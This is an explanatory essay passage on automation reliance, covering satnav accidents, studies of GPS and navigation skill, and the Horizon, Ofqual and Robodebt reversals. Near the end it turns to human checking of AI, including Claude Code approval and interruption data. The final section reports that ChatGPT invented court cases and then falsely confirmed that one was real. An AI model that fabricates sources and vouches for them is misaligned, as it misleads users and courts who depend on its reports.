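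Other drivers can also make a bad route look safe. In November 2023, Google Maps offered drivers returning from Las Vegas a shortcut that turned out to be a dirt track in the Mojave Desert (Pujol, 2026, *Google Maps les envoie en plein désert, 5 000 dollars de dégâts*). A line of cars ahead on such a track may reassure a driver, but if they are all following the same app, they are not an independent check on its route, just as the *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot was not an independent check on the ship's GPS receiver.

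### Who takes the blame

The driver usually takes the blame. In 2009 English magistrates convicted a man of careless driving after he followed his satnav up a steep track in West Yorkshire and his BMW stopped at the edge of a drop. They did not accept the satnav's directions as an excuse.

The two bridge cases are harder because the drivers may not have been careless. Paxson's family sued Google in September 2023, along with the companies and the individual they say were responsible for the bridge and the surrounding land. Their strongest evidence against Google is that a local resident had used the app's "suggest an edit" feature to report the collapse in September and November 2020. Google confirmed receiving the reports, but according to the lawsuit it did nothing more, and the app still showed the bridge as passable in April 2023. A Google spokesperson told Schoenbaum that the company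 aimed to provide accurate routes and was reviewing the lawsuit.

McGraw Hill's *Family Sues Google for Father's Death* (2023) discusses whether Google owed Paxson a duty of care and whether contributory negligence bars the family's claim. Under that rule, someone in North Carolina who was even slightly careless can usually recover nothing, so what Paxson could have seen may decide whether his family receives any money. The rule does not protect a grossly negligent defendant, and the family alleges that Google was grossly negligent. No court seems to have ruled on Google's liability yet.

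In India, police opened a case against four engineers from the Public Works Department and an unnamed Google Maps official. The Standard's *India probes Google Maps after three deaths* (2024) reports that Google said it was assisting the investigation. The case has apparently had no public outcome since. Outlook Business' *Google Maps' Wrong Direction in UP Accident Triggers Accountability Debate* describes a dispute over whether Indian consumer law covers a free service like Google Maps.

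Both the map company and the people in charge of the road seem to be at fault. Google could have corrected its map, and those responsible for each bridge, who knew or should have known that it was impassable, could have blocked it off. That would also have protected drivers who weren't using a satnav.

### Time saved and routes refused

Despite these accidents, satnavs have helped drivers on billions of ordinary journeys. In 2007 the Dutch research institute TNO reported that drivers in an unfamiliar area covered 16% less distance and took 18% less time with a satnav than without one. TomTom, which makes satnavs, commissioned the study, so the figures may be generous, but a large saving is plausible because reading a map while driving alone is hard. Driving a shorter distance also reduces the risk of an ordinary crash. Lin and colleagues think that navigation technology has probably saved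 many lives, for example by guiding people to emergency services.

Most drivers are less obedient than those in the news. In 2012 Barry Brown and Eric Laurier published a study of people using satnavs on everyday drives. They argued that following a satnav takes skill, because drivers constantly interpret its instructions, combine them with what they can see and sometimes ignore them. The drivers in the study coped with bad routes, outdated maps and badly timed instructions. Some made deliberate detours while the device kept directing them back. The drivers also wanted a wider choice of routes.

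Drivers are much less likely to follow route advice in areas they know. In the early 1990s Peter Bonsall, at the University of Leeds, had people choose routes through a simulated road network with computer advice. They were more willing to follow the advice if earlier advice had been good and other evidence supported it, and less willing when they knew the network. Briane Samson and Yasuyuki Sumi found much the same on real roads in 2019. Many of the 17 drivers they studied, mostly in the Philippines and Japan, kept to familiar routes unless they were in a hurry. The drivers also rejected routes that used unfamiliar roads or seemed unsuitable for driving.

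This is mostly sensible, since a local driver may know about a school or a flooded lane that the map leaves out. But some of these drivers probably lost time by following habit, and the study was too small to show how often they were right. None of these studies gives an override rate comparable with a lender's, because a driver who leaves the suggested route may have rejected it, missed a turning or stopped for petrol.

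Familiarity may also help explain why 78% of the drivers in the news reports were away from home, since drivers are less likely to spot a bad route on roads they don't know. But people also use satnavs more on unfamiliar roads, so more satnav accidents would happen there even if each trip were equally risky.

### Warnings, better maps and road signs

Many satnavs start each journey with a message telling the driver to pay attention to the road. Lin and colleagues regard such blanket warnings as ineffective. The message is the same for a trip to the supermarket as for a drive across a desert, so it doesn't help drivers recognise when they need to be careful. Students in Skitka's flight-simulator study likewise ignored the word "Verify" when it appeared beside every instruction.

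A warning that appears only when the risk is unusual should work better. Lin and colleagues suggest that when a driver chooses the shortest route, the satnav should warn that the route may cross unsafe territory. They also propose that the satnav should ask the driver to look around and confirm that the car is on a road if its measured position stays slightly off the road on the map. A similar prompt would have helped the *Royal Majesty*'s officers when their GPS lost its signal.

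Better maps would prevent more of these accidents, because they do not depend on how the driver reacts. Lin and colleagues recommend that map companies leave out a road until they know at least its surface and height clearance. They also want routing software to take account of the vehicle and the weather, so that it would not send an ordinary car down a dirt road after 20 cm of rain. They do not discuss the problem that an ambulance might have trouble finding people who live on the omitted roads. Keeping these roads on the map but assuming a low speed on them would avoid this, and the software would choose them only when there was no good alternative.

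Companies also need to act on reports of errors, and the resident who wrote to Google about the Hickory bridge is not the only person who has struggled to get a mistake fixed. Kast and Oldani (2026), in *Southfield homeowner says GPS apps are sending drivers across his front lawn*, describe a man in Michigan who could not get the apps to stop. Companies can't accept every report, because some people lie. In 2016 a resident of Takoma Park, Maryland, admitted sending the navigation app Waze false reports of accidents to keep commuters off his street. But companies can check a report against the movements of other users' phones. Paxson's family argue that Google should have noticed that nobody had driven over the bridge since 2013.

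A mistake in a widely used map can affect many people at once. *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* (deCourville, 2026) reports that a software fault in September 2026 led to days of major traffic problems. When many drivers follow the same wrong directions, the resulting traffic also delays drivers who know the right way.

In 2007 the Vale of Glamorgan council, in Wales, tried out a sign telling lorry drivers to ignore their satnavs after vehicles kept getting stuck in the village of St Hilary. The US National Park Service warns visitors that satnavs are notoriously unreliable in Death Valley, and an Arizona sheriff issued a new warning about Google Maps in the summer of 2026. There is little evidence on how well such warnings work, but a roadside sign should persuade more people than a general warning they read before leaving home, because drivers see it where they have to decide,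 whichever app they use, and whoever put it up knew the road.

On a dark night, a driver can miss a sign or decide to trust the satnav over it. A solid barrier across the road would probably have saved Paxson and the three men in India, even if nobody had corrected the map.

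## What satnav does to the ability to navigate

Few wrong routes have a barrier to stop drivers who don't know where they are. To notice the other wrong routes, a driver may need to know roughly where the destination is and which way the car is heading. If years of following a satnav erode that knowledge, people become worse at catching its mistakes as they come to depend on it more. This would be an example of skill loss, a decline in the ability to do a task unaided after a tool has taken it over.

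A satnav might keep a driver from learning the layout of a particular town, or it might weaken the driver's ability to learn the layout of any town. Only the second is a loss of skill, but either would make it harder for the driver to notice a wrong route.

### Turns and mental maps

*Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation* (Dahmani and Bohbot, 2020) describes two ways of navigating without a satnav. One is to learn a sequence of turns, such as left at the church and right at the bridge. The other is to learn where landmarks lie relative to one another, which psychologists call a cognitive map. A sequence of turns works well on a daily commute but is little help after a missed turn. Someone with a cognitive map can work out another route and can tell when a satnav is leading away from the destination. Cognitive maps depend on a brain region called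 the hippocampus, while sequences of turns depend on the caudate nucleus, which also handles habits.

Dahmani and Bohbot used a virtual maze to find out which method people rely on to navigate. Twelve paths fan out from a central platform, with mountains, pyramids and a pond in the distance. People see two neighbouring paths at a time and learn which one leads to an object. The researchers then pair each path with its neighbour on the other side. Someone who learned to go left on seeing the pyramids now takes the wrong path, because the path with the object is now on the right. Someone who learned that the path lies just to the right of the pyramids still finds the object.

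A driver using a satnav follows a sequence of turns without having to remember it. Brain scans suggest that people who follow instructions can do so without consulting a mental map. In *Hippocampal and prefrontal processing of network topology to simulate the future*, Javadi, Emo and colleagues (2017) trained 24 people on the streets of Soho, in London, and scanned them the next day while they watched films of ten routes there. On five routes, people had to choose the shortest way to a destination at each junction, and they were right about 80% of the time. On the other five, the researchers told them which button to press.

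When people found their own way, activity in one part of the hippocampus rose when they entered a street with more connections than the last one, and fell when they entered a street with fewer. This pattern disappeared when they pressed buttons as instructed. But the researchers had also told them not to navigate on those routes, whereas a driver with a satnav is free to keep track of the streets. The experiment didn't test whether years of using a satnav change the brain.

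### What people learn on a guided route

In 2008 Ishikawa and three colleagues published an experiment in which people walked six routes. One group used a mobile GPS device, another used paper maps, and a third had no aid but had already walked each route once with an experimenter. At the end of each route, people estimated the direction of the starting point and drew the route's shape.

*GPS use and navigation ability* (Miola, Muffato and colleagues, 2024) reviews this experiment and 22 other studies. In the experiment, the GPS users were as good as the others at reaching their destinations, but they walked further and stopped more often. Their drawings and direction estimates were worse than those of the people with no aid. That comparison is a little unfair, since the people with no aid were walking each route for the second time.

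The British Psychological Society reports that the researchers partly blamed the device. People were not used to it, its small screen could not always show both their position and their destination, and its constant updates encouraged them to look at the screen instead of the street. Smartphones have made the first two problems less serious. In a 2019 study by Ishikawa, GPS users still took longer and stopped more often than people with paper maps, but they estimated directions equally well.

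Other experiments have also had design problems. *Smartphones and Cognition* describes one in which Burnett and Lee asked experienced drivers to find their way around a simulated neighbourhood. Half could study a map for as long as they liked before setting off. The others had 20 seconds with the map and then followed spoken directions. The guided drivers learned less about the route, but they had also spent less time with the map. A 2012 experiment by Münzer and colleagues showed a trade-off more clearly. People who followed turn-by-turn directions made fewer wrong turns than people who used a map or compass display, but learned less about the layout.

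Miola and colleagues combined 81 results from 18 of the studies. The table gives the average correlation with GPS use, where 0 means no relationship and −1 would mean that navigation always got worse as GPS use rose.

| Measure | Average correlation with GPS use | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of a place | −0.18 | −0.28 to −0.08 |
| Self-rated sense of direction | −0.25 | −0.39 to −0.12 |
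| Success in finding the way | 0.07 | −0.28 to 0.41 |

A correlation of −0.18 is small, and GPS use would account for only about 3% of the variation in how well people know a place. Of six experiments that compared people's knowledge of a place with and without GPS, two found that GPS users knew less, two found no difference and two found that they knew more. In one of the last two, people could keep using the GPS during the test, which would explain the result. All five studies that looked for a correlation between GPS use and knowledge found that heavier users knew less. Miola and colleagues judged 16 of the 23 studies to have a moderate or high risk of bias.

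People probably learn less about a route when a satnav directs them along it, but the effect is smaller and less consistent than is commonly believed.

### Whether satnavs make people worse at navigating

People who say they use satnavs a lot tend to rate their own sense of direction as poor. This may be because people who depend on satnavs stop exercising their own ability, an explanation that *How is GPS used?* (2024) discusses. Alternatively, poor navigators may use satnavs more because they need them more.

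A survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. If satnavs had no effect on ability, but poor navigators used them for five hours a week and good navigators for two, a survey would still find that heavy users navigate worse. *GPS use negatively affects environmental learning through spatial transformation abilities* (Ruginski, Creem-Regehr and colleagues, 2019) linked long-term GPS use to weaker skill at mentally rotating objects and imagining other viewpoints, and linked that weaker skill to learning less about a new environment. Despite its title, the study cannot show that GPS use was the cause, because it compared people at a single point in time.

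Following the same people for years gives better evidence, because researchers can compare heavy and light users who started at the same level. Randomly assigning people to spend months with or without a satnav, then having them all navigate unaided, would be better still. The short experiments on guided routes do not show how satnav use affects the ability to navigate, even when they assign people at random, because they measure what people learned about one place.

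Dahmani and Bohbot tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, and retested 13 of them about three years later. In the first test, those who had used GPS for more hours in their lives relied less on mental maps and noticed fewer landmarks, with correlations of about −0.2. Among the 13 retested, those who had used GPS more between the two tests had declined more on some measures, including how well they could draw the layout of a maze (a correlation of −0.52).

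The researchers had not originally planned a follow-up, and it included only 13 people. Seven of its 22 correlations were statistically significant, all in the direction of harm. Chance alone would produce about one, but many of the measures overlap, so a few unusual people could have affected several of them.

Dahmani and Bohbot argue that GPS use probably caused the decline. They reason that if poor navigators had chosen to use GPS more, heavy users would have rated their own sense of direction lower than light users did, and they didn't. But these ratings were a bad guide to performance. They had no significant relationship with results in one of the two mazes, and in the other, people who rated themselves highly did worse on part of the test. Poor navigators could therefore have used GPS more without rating themselves as poor.

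The study closest to the ideal experiment found no harm to navigation. Fajnerová, Greguš and colleagues (2018), in *Could Prolonged Usage of GPS Navigation Implemented in Augmented Reality Smart Glasses*, asked 17 people to navigate for three months with glasses that displayed GPS directions, while 16 others walked without GPS. Both groups took tests in a virtual town before and after, and the glasses made no significant difference to how well people found their way without GPS. Brain scans suggested that the hippocampus had become less closely linked with some other regions in the glasses group, but the researchers ran over 120 comparisons without correcting for how many they ran, and called the result exploratory.

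This is weak evidence that satnavs are safe, because the groups were small and not randomly assigned. For example, people who already wore ordinary glasses went into the group without GPS. Exposure was also low, since people spent an average of only about 15 hours in three months walking or cycling with the glasses on and receiving GPS positions.

A much larger study also found little sign of harm. In *Video gaming, but not reliance on GPS, is associated with spatial navigation* (Yavuz, He and colleagues, 2024), 817 Americans played a phone game in which they memorised a map and then steered a boat to a series of points without it. People who relied heavily on GPS took routes about as efficient as everyone else's. The study used nearly the same questionnaire about GPS reliance as Dahmani and Bohbot, but a different navigation task, which might explain the different result. Satnavs could still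 have done harm if the people who relied on them heavily had started out as better navigators, but this seems unlikely.

The idea that poor navigators spend more time using satnavs has weak support too. *Spatial Cognition in the Field* (Stieger, Volsa and colleagues, 2026) followed 217 people in Canada and Australia for two weeks, using records from their phones to measure their Google Maps use. They used it for an average of 13 minutes a day, and their use was not significantly related to their self-rated sense of direction. Hours of GPS use were also unrelated to self-rated sense of direction in the Montreal study, but people who felt more dependent on GPS rated their sense of direction much lower (a correlation of −0.58). People who doubt their sense of direction seem to feel more dependent on satnavs, even if they don't spend more time using them.

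Long satnav use may well weaken people's ability to navigate a little, but nobody has shown that it weakens it a lot.

### Inuit hunters and GPS in Igloolik

Navigation skills matter more where there are no roads or signs. Inuit hunters around Igloolik, in the Canadian Arctic, traditionally found their way by the wind, the shapes of snowdrifts, the stars, tides and currents, the behaviour of animals and hundreds of memorised place names. Learning this took years of travelling with experienced hunters. In *Satellite Culture*, Aporta and Higgs (2005) studied what changed when hunters began to carry GPS receivers.

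McGill University's *Aporta (2005) GIS, Wayfinding, and the Device Paradigm* reports that GPS receivers made Arctic travel safer, simpler and more efficient. But some younger travellers no longer learned the place names, wind directions, established trails or signs of safe sea ice. When they got lost, they could not always tell experienced hunters over the radio where they were. A receiver can break or freeze, and even a working one may suggest a dangerous route. Dahmani and Bohbot, citing this research, note that the most direct route in the Arctic is rarely the best, because it does not account for safety. Hunters need to be able to read the ice and snow to see what is wrong with such a route.

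GPS was probably not the main reason younger hunters knew less. Popular Science's *GPS gives directions, but what does it take away?* explains that many of the residents who knew the most were in their seventies or eighties and belonged to the last generation born on the land. Younger people had less chance to learn navigation skills, whether or not they owned a receiver. But GPS let them travel without those skills, which gave them less reason to learn.

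Aporta and Higgs drew on the philosopher Albert Borgmann, who argued that modern devices deliver a result while removing the need to engage with the world. They suggested that Borgmann would advise hunters to add GPS to traditional navigation rather than replace it. The paper appeared in *Current Anthropology* alongside comments on it and has continued to draw objections. McGill University's *Satellite Culture (Indigenous GIS)* dismisses such advice as nagging based on abstract values, with little place in a harsh environment.

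There is also a practical reason for the advice, since a hunter with the old skills can get home when the receiver fails. But these skills take years to learn, and their value as a backup depends on how often receivers fail and whether a spare receiver would be enough.

### Which wrong routes a driver can still notice

Drivers can notice many of a satnav's worst mistakes without any navigational skill, such as when there is water ahead or the road narrows to a footpath. Noticing other mistakes takes only a little knowledge of geography. The skiers who ended up 715 km from La Plagne could have caught the mistake by knowing roughly where in the Alps the resort was and looking at the whole route before they left.

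Lost navigation skills would explain few of these accidents, even if satnavs turned out to cause a good deal of that loss. Drivers need a mental map when the wrong road looks much like the right one, but even excellent navigators have no mental map of a place they have never been, and most of the drivers in the news reports were away from home. A good sense of direction also wouldn't have told Alicia Sanchez that hardly anyone used the track in Death Valley.

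Satnavs may do more to weaken people's checking of the route on journeys they make repeatedly. Someone who has followed a satnav to the same hospital twenty times may still not know where it is, and so may not notice if the satnav one day directs them to a different hospital with a similar name. This is partly a guess, because most of the experiments tested people on routes they had only just learned.

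How people use a satnav probably also matters. Mingon, Gillett and Sutton (2026), in *Being Where?*, point out that people's knowledge of places was patchy long before GPS. They argue that some users hand over all attention to the device while others combine it skilfully with what they know. The design of the device can encourage either habit. *Relationships between Methods for Presenting Information on Navigation Tools and Users' Wayfinding* reports that people whose device showed them a route simply followed it and recognised fewer scenes afterwards than people who planned their own route on a paper map.

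Dahmani and Bohbot suggest that satnavs could mention landmarks in their directions to draw attention back to the surroundings. This would also make some of the satnav's mistakes easier to catch. A driver who hears "turn left after the church" and sees no church has a reason to doubt it, even without a mental map of the area.

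## When reliance on an automated system was reversed, 1999 to 2026

Weather forecasts, credit scores, calculators, spell-checkers and satnavs are a biased sample because all five are still in use. They had setbacks, such as the 13 years in which Britain had no official public forecasts, but people eventually accepted all of them. If people doubted 100 new tools, came to trust 60 and abandoned the other 40, a historian who studied only the tools still in use would find that the doubts had faded in all 60 cases.

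Institutions relied on, and later disowned, the British Post Office's Horizon accounting software, the algorithm that graded England's school-leavers in 2020, and an Australian debt-collection scheme known as Robodebt. These cases show that reliance on an automated system can be reversed and what delayed the reversal. Because all three are notorious failures, they cannot show how often such reversals happen.

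### Horizon and the missing money

The Post Office began installing Horizon in its branches in 1999. Subpostmasters, the self-employed managers who ran most branches, entered each transaction, and Horizon calculated how much cash the branch should hold. If it held less, the Post Office usually made the subpostmaster pay the difference. It also prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting.

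Faults in the software could create a shortfall when no money was missing. In October 2015 a subpostmistress in Dalmellington, Scotland, transferred £8,000 in cash to a smaller branch. The screen did not respond when she pressed Enter, so she pressed it again, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. Its records now showed £32,000 at the smaller branch, so £24,000 appeared to be missing. Fujitsu, which ran Horizon, found that similar duplications had occurred more than 100 times. Four identical entries are fairly easy to recognise as a mistake, but many subpostmasters saw only a total they could not explain.

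The law made such figures hard to challenge. Harris (2025) explains that before 2000, courts could admit computer evidence only if someone showed that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, and courts have since presumed that a computer was working unless there is evidence that it was not. This was a reasonable way to save effort, since most computer records are right and few defendants dispute them. In principle, according to EWI's *Call for evidence*, anyone who shows that the software may have been faulty shifts the burden of proof to the other side. But Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out that defendants are unlikely to get the evidence they need without access to the system. Fujitsu kept records of known faults, and its staff could change branch accounts remotely, while subpostmasters could see only their own screens.

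High average reliability did not protect innocent subpostmasters either. Suppose 10,000 branches each produce a monthly account, and one account in 10,000 shows a large false shortfall. That makes 12 false shortfalls a year. If 12 subpostmasters a year also steal, half of those with a large shortfall are innocent, even though the software is right 99.99% of the time.

Subpostmasters were also isolated, and many later testified that the Post Office's helpline had told them nobody else was having problems. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called the helpline 91 times about shortfalls he could not explain. The Post Office sued him. He could not afford a lawyer, so he represented himself, and he lost in 2007. The judge ordered him to pay the shortfall and about £321,000 in costs, which bankrupted him. Facing that risk, other subpostmasters had good reason to pay the shortfalls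 or plead guilty.

### How the Post Office lost its case

Computer Weekly, a trade magazine, first reported on the problem in May 2009, and Alan Bates, a former subpostmaster, brought many of those affected together later that year. In 2013 forensic accountants hired by the Post Office reported faults in Horizon. A lawyer also warned the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer had given evidence in prosecutions without disclosing faults he knew about. The Post Office prosecuted few people after that but kept defending the system. *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes* (Payne, 2025) reports the public inquiry's finding that Post Office bosses should have known Horizon was faulty. Much of the delay therefore came from the Post Office protecting itself after it had received evidence that Horizon was wrong, not only from automation bias.

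The Post Office could have stopped relying on Horizon's figures at any time, but a court had to make it stop. Bates and 554 others sued, and on 16 December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that the original version of Horizon had not been remotely robust. He found the version then in use much better, and the Post Office kept using it, but it had lost the argument that Horizon's figures proved a debt or a theft.

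Overturning the convictions took longer. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 in April 2021 because the Post Office had failed to investigate and to disclose evidence. Most of the others still stood in January 2024, when a television drama caused a public outcry. That May, Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions at once, accepting that this would clear some guilty people. Dillon, in *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal*, puts the number of wrongful prosecutions at over 900.

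By the end of July 2026, over 13,300 claimants had received about £1,666 million, according to *Post Office Horizon financial redress data as of 31 July 2026* (2026). The total had been £499 million in November 2024. Most claimants had never been prosecuted but had lost money over shortfalls. Some accepted a fixed sum without a detailed assessment, so a payment does not always mean that someone traced a fault. In July 2026 the inquiry's chair wrote that the remaining five volumes of his report were still some months from being finished (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* reports that the police are waiting for the volumes before recommending charges.

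### The presumption survives

The legal presumption that computers are reliable remained in place after the Post Office lost faith in Horizon. The government asked for evidence on the presumption in January 2025. In March 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to abolish it, which is reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). Under the amendment, courts would have admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew the amendment after the minister offered to change the rules of criminal procedure instead.

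The main objection is that almost every criminal case involves computer evidence, so having to prove each time that the computer worked would slow the courts badly. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the procedure rules, raised this concern in its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026), though it approved draft changes for ministers to discuss with peers. The amendment largely met the objection, because undisputed evidence would have needed no such proof. France, Germany and India have stricter rules, according to a letter from the minister that Lord Arbuthnot described in the March debate. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which the committee made on 29 June, did not include the draft changes.

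The reversal has not fully extended to other software either. Before Horizon, some branches used a program called Capture, which also had faults. Lord Beamish said in the same debate that the government had agreed to compensate Capture's victims, but that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal against a Capture conviction (Parallel Parliament). He also said the Post Office had spent over £100 million defending Horizon.

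### The exam grades that lasted four days

England cancelled its school exams in March 2020 because of COVID-19. Teachers instead predicted each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. For A-levels, the exams that most universities use for admission, the predictions would have given about 38% of entries an A or A*, compared with 25% the year before. The government wanted grades to stay in line with earlier years, so Ofqual, the exam regulator, calculated them with an algorithm.

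For each subject at each school, the algorithm estimated the share of pupils who should get each grade:

predicted share = past share + r × (expected share this year − expected share in past years)

The past share came from the school's results between 2017 and 2019. The expected shares were based on how pupils with similar results in earlier exams usually did nationally, and r was the proportion of pupils whose earlier results were available. Suppose 10% of a school's physics pupils got an A or better in those years. Their earlier exam results had suggested 15%, the earlier results of this year's pupils suggest 20%, and r is 1. The predicted share is then 10% + (20% − 15%), or 15%. In a class of 20, the three pupils whom the teacher ranked highest get an A or better, and the fourth gets a lower grade regardless of ability.

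Ofqual then adjusted the results slightly to fit national totals. In very small classes it used the teachers' grades, because a few past results are a poor guide. This helped private schools, which tend to have smaller classes. The share of their grades that were A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points from the year before, compared with 2.0 points at comprehensive schools.

Pupils received their grades on 13 August. The algorithm had lowered 39.1% of the teachers' predictions, 35.6% by one grade and 3.5% by two or more. Nobody knows what the pupils would have scored in an exam, so these figures don't measure the algorithm's errors. But the algorithm could get the overall distribution right and still give many pupils the wrong grade. Ofqual had tested it on the 2019 results, ranking pupils by their actual exam marks because it had no teacher rankings for that year. Even with that advantage,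 the algorithm often gave pupils a different grade from the one they had received.

Teachers could compare the algorithm's grades with their own predictions as soon as the results arrived. Pupils all got their results on the same morning, and many had lost university places, so they knew at once that others were affected too. Schools could not override the algorithm and had only narrow grounds for appeal. But Ofqual and the education secretary could withdraw its grades nationally, and they did so on 17 August after protests and pressure from MPs. Each pupil then got the teacher's grade or the algorithm's, whichever was higher.

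The reversal quickly ended a bad process, but it does not show that the teachers' grades were more accurate. Teachers had predicted far more top grades than pupils normally earn, and some university courses now had more qualified applicants than places. People had seen the algorithm make obvious mistakes, and they preferred human judgments whose mistakes were harder to see.

### How Robodebt invented debts

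Australia's welfare agency had long checked the earnings that people on benefits reported against tax records, and staff had looked into the differences. From 2015, a new scheme automated much of this work. Benefits depended on income in each fortnight, but tax records often gave only a yearly total. If someone did not supply better evidence, the system divided the total evenly across the period of employment in the tax record, which could be the whole year.

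A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and correctly claim a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other half. Their earnings of A$26,000 would average A$1,000 over the year's 26 fortnights, and the system would assume they had earned that amount in each fortnight on benefits. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, the system would calculate that they were entitled to only A$50 and had been overpaid A$450 each time. Over 13 fortnights, this would produce a debt of A$5,850 when the person owed nothing.

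Averaging works for people with steady incomes, but people who claim benefits for part of a year often have very uneven incomes. The method was therefore least reliable for the people the agency applied it to. Many could see that their debt was wrong but had to prove it with payslips that might be several years old.

In 2014, before the scheme began, government lawyers advised that averaging income in this way was inconsistent with the law. The number of letters rose sharply in 2016, and from that December people shared their stories online and in the press. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard appeals, ruled in several cases that an averaged income did not prove a debt. The agency neither appealed nor changed its practice. His rulings cancelled individual debts, but only ministers and senior officials could stop the scheme.

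In November 2019, the Australian government stopped relying on income averaging alone to calculate welfare debts, shortly before conceding a test case in the Federal Court. By then it had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million. It agreed to refund what it had collected and cancel the rest, and a settlement approved in 2021 added A$112 million in compensation.

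A royal commission then uncovered evidence that had not been considered in the first settlement. In June 2026 a judge approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 people. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at over A$2.4 billion. The new payments are due before the end of 2026 and will be tax free, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. The company that funded the lawsuit has appealed over its share, Caulfield (2026) reports in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*.

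### Four days or twenty years

The table shows how long each reversal took, counted both from the system's first use and from an early public warning. A parliamentary committee gave the warning about the exam grades a month before results day.

| System | First use | Early public warning | Reversal | Time from first use | Time from warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 1999 | May 2009 | December 2019 | About 20 years | Over 10 years |
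| Exam algorithm | 13 August 2020 | 11 July 2020 | 17 August 2020 | 4 days | 37 days |
| Robodebt | 2015 | December 2016 | November 2019 | Over 4 years | About 3 years |

Contact between victims probably helped to get these systems reversed. Pupils were in touch with one another from the first morning, while many subpostmasters spent years believing that they were the only ones affected. People with false Robodebts found one another within months of the scheme's expansion, but the government still took about three years to back down. Victims who know they are right also need someone with the power to stop the system and a reason to do it.

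Stopping was unusually easy for Ofqual. It already had the teachers' grades, Scotland had abandoned a similar system six days earlier, and university places depended on a quick decision. Stopping was harder for the Australian government, which would have to give up money it had counted on, and for the Post Office, which would have to admit that it had helped to convict innocent people. It became harder the longer they waited, because every further prosecution or false debt added to what they would have to admit and repay.

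Three cases cannot show which of these differences mattered most, because the exam grades had nearly every advantage at once. Among the five surviving tools, credit scores resemble the three systems more than calculators or satnavs do, because institutions also impose them on people who cannot decline to use them. Errors in credit files also affect people who don't know one another, as Horizon's did, although European courts have since given people a right to an explanation of an automated credit assessment.

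The three reversals are a biased sample too. Each happened because somebody proved the system was wrong, often with records the institution had not wanted to release. If nobody had obtained Fujitsu's records, Horizon might still look like a tool that people had doubted at first and then learned to trust.

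## Checking and overruling AI systems, 2022 to 2026

Subpostmasters had to use Horizon, but most people who use AI chatbots chose to. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. *How Americans use AI at work, according to new Gallup poll* (North State Journal, 2026) reports that 21% of American workers used AI at work at least occasionally in 2023. *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes* (Kemp, 2026) reports that the share reached half in February 2026, although only 41% of employees said their organisation had adopted AI. By August, Gallup put the share at 53%, but only 16% used AI every day. One enthusiast, a 70-year-old shop assistant at the American hardware chain Home Depot, uses an AI assistant on his phone about once an hour to ask about products he doesn't know well.

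In 2025 Nicole Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne published a survey of about 48,000 people in 47 countries. Of these, 66% said they used AI regularly, but only 46% said they were willing to trust it. Someone who distrusts AI in general may still think it good enough for drafting an email. But about two-thirds of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it.

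### How often people check

The summaries at the top of Google's search results are among the easiest AI answers to check because they link to their sources. Pew Research Center studied the browsing records of 900 US adults for March 2025 and found that 58% had seen at least one summary. According to PPC Land's *AI search summaries reduce link clicks for Google users*, people clicked a link in the summary on 1% of visits to results pages with a summary. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to results pages without a summary.

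So on at least nine visits in ten with a summary, people opened neither a source nor an ordinary result. Even without a summary, they opened no result on 85% of visits. This is sensible for someone who wants to know an actor's age, but the figures do not show whether people checked more when the question was important. One study cited in *The Decision to Verify* (2026) suggests they may not. In that study, people answering medical questions with AI checked facts significantly less than people without it, and did worse.

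AI agents carry out tasks as well as answering questions, so users also have to decide how closely to supervise them. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined this in Claude Code, the company's programming agent, which by default asked the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this rose to over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the agent's work between starting on an instruction and stopping), compared with 5% for new users.

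Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch for trouble. This is plausible, but some of the increase in interruptions may only reflect a change in how people refuse an action. Users who approve each action can refuse one without interrupting, but once they turn approvals off, they have to interrupt the agent to stop it. Not every interruption is an override, either. About a third supplied missing information or corrections, and 17% happened because the agent was slow or doing too much.

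Users who turn off approvals may also lose less protection than it seems. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the agent's plans. In a test with 1,053 paid testers, only 13.6% refused a clearly dangerous command inserted by the researchers. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, as automation complacency would predict. Anthropic had an interest in this result, since it was about to stop asking for approvals by default, and the testers were not risking their own work. Even so, a person who has approved 50 harmless commands is unlikely to read the next one carefully.

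### Invented citations in court

Chatbots sometimes invent court cases, complete with names and quotations. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, describes the first famous example, from 2023, in which a Manhattan judge penalised two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered yes. Like the *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot, this check relied on the same faulty source as the information being checked.

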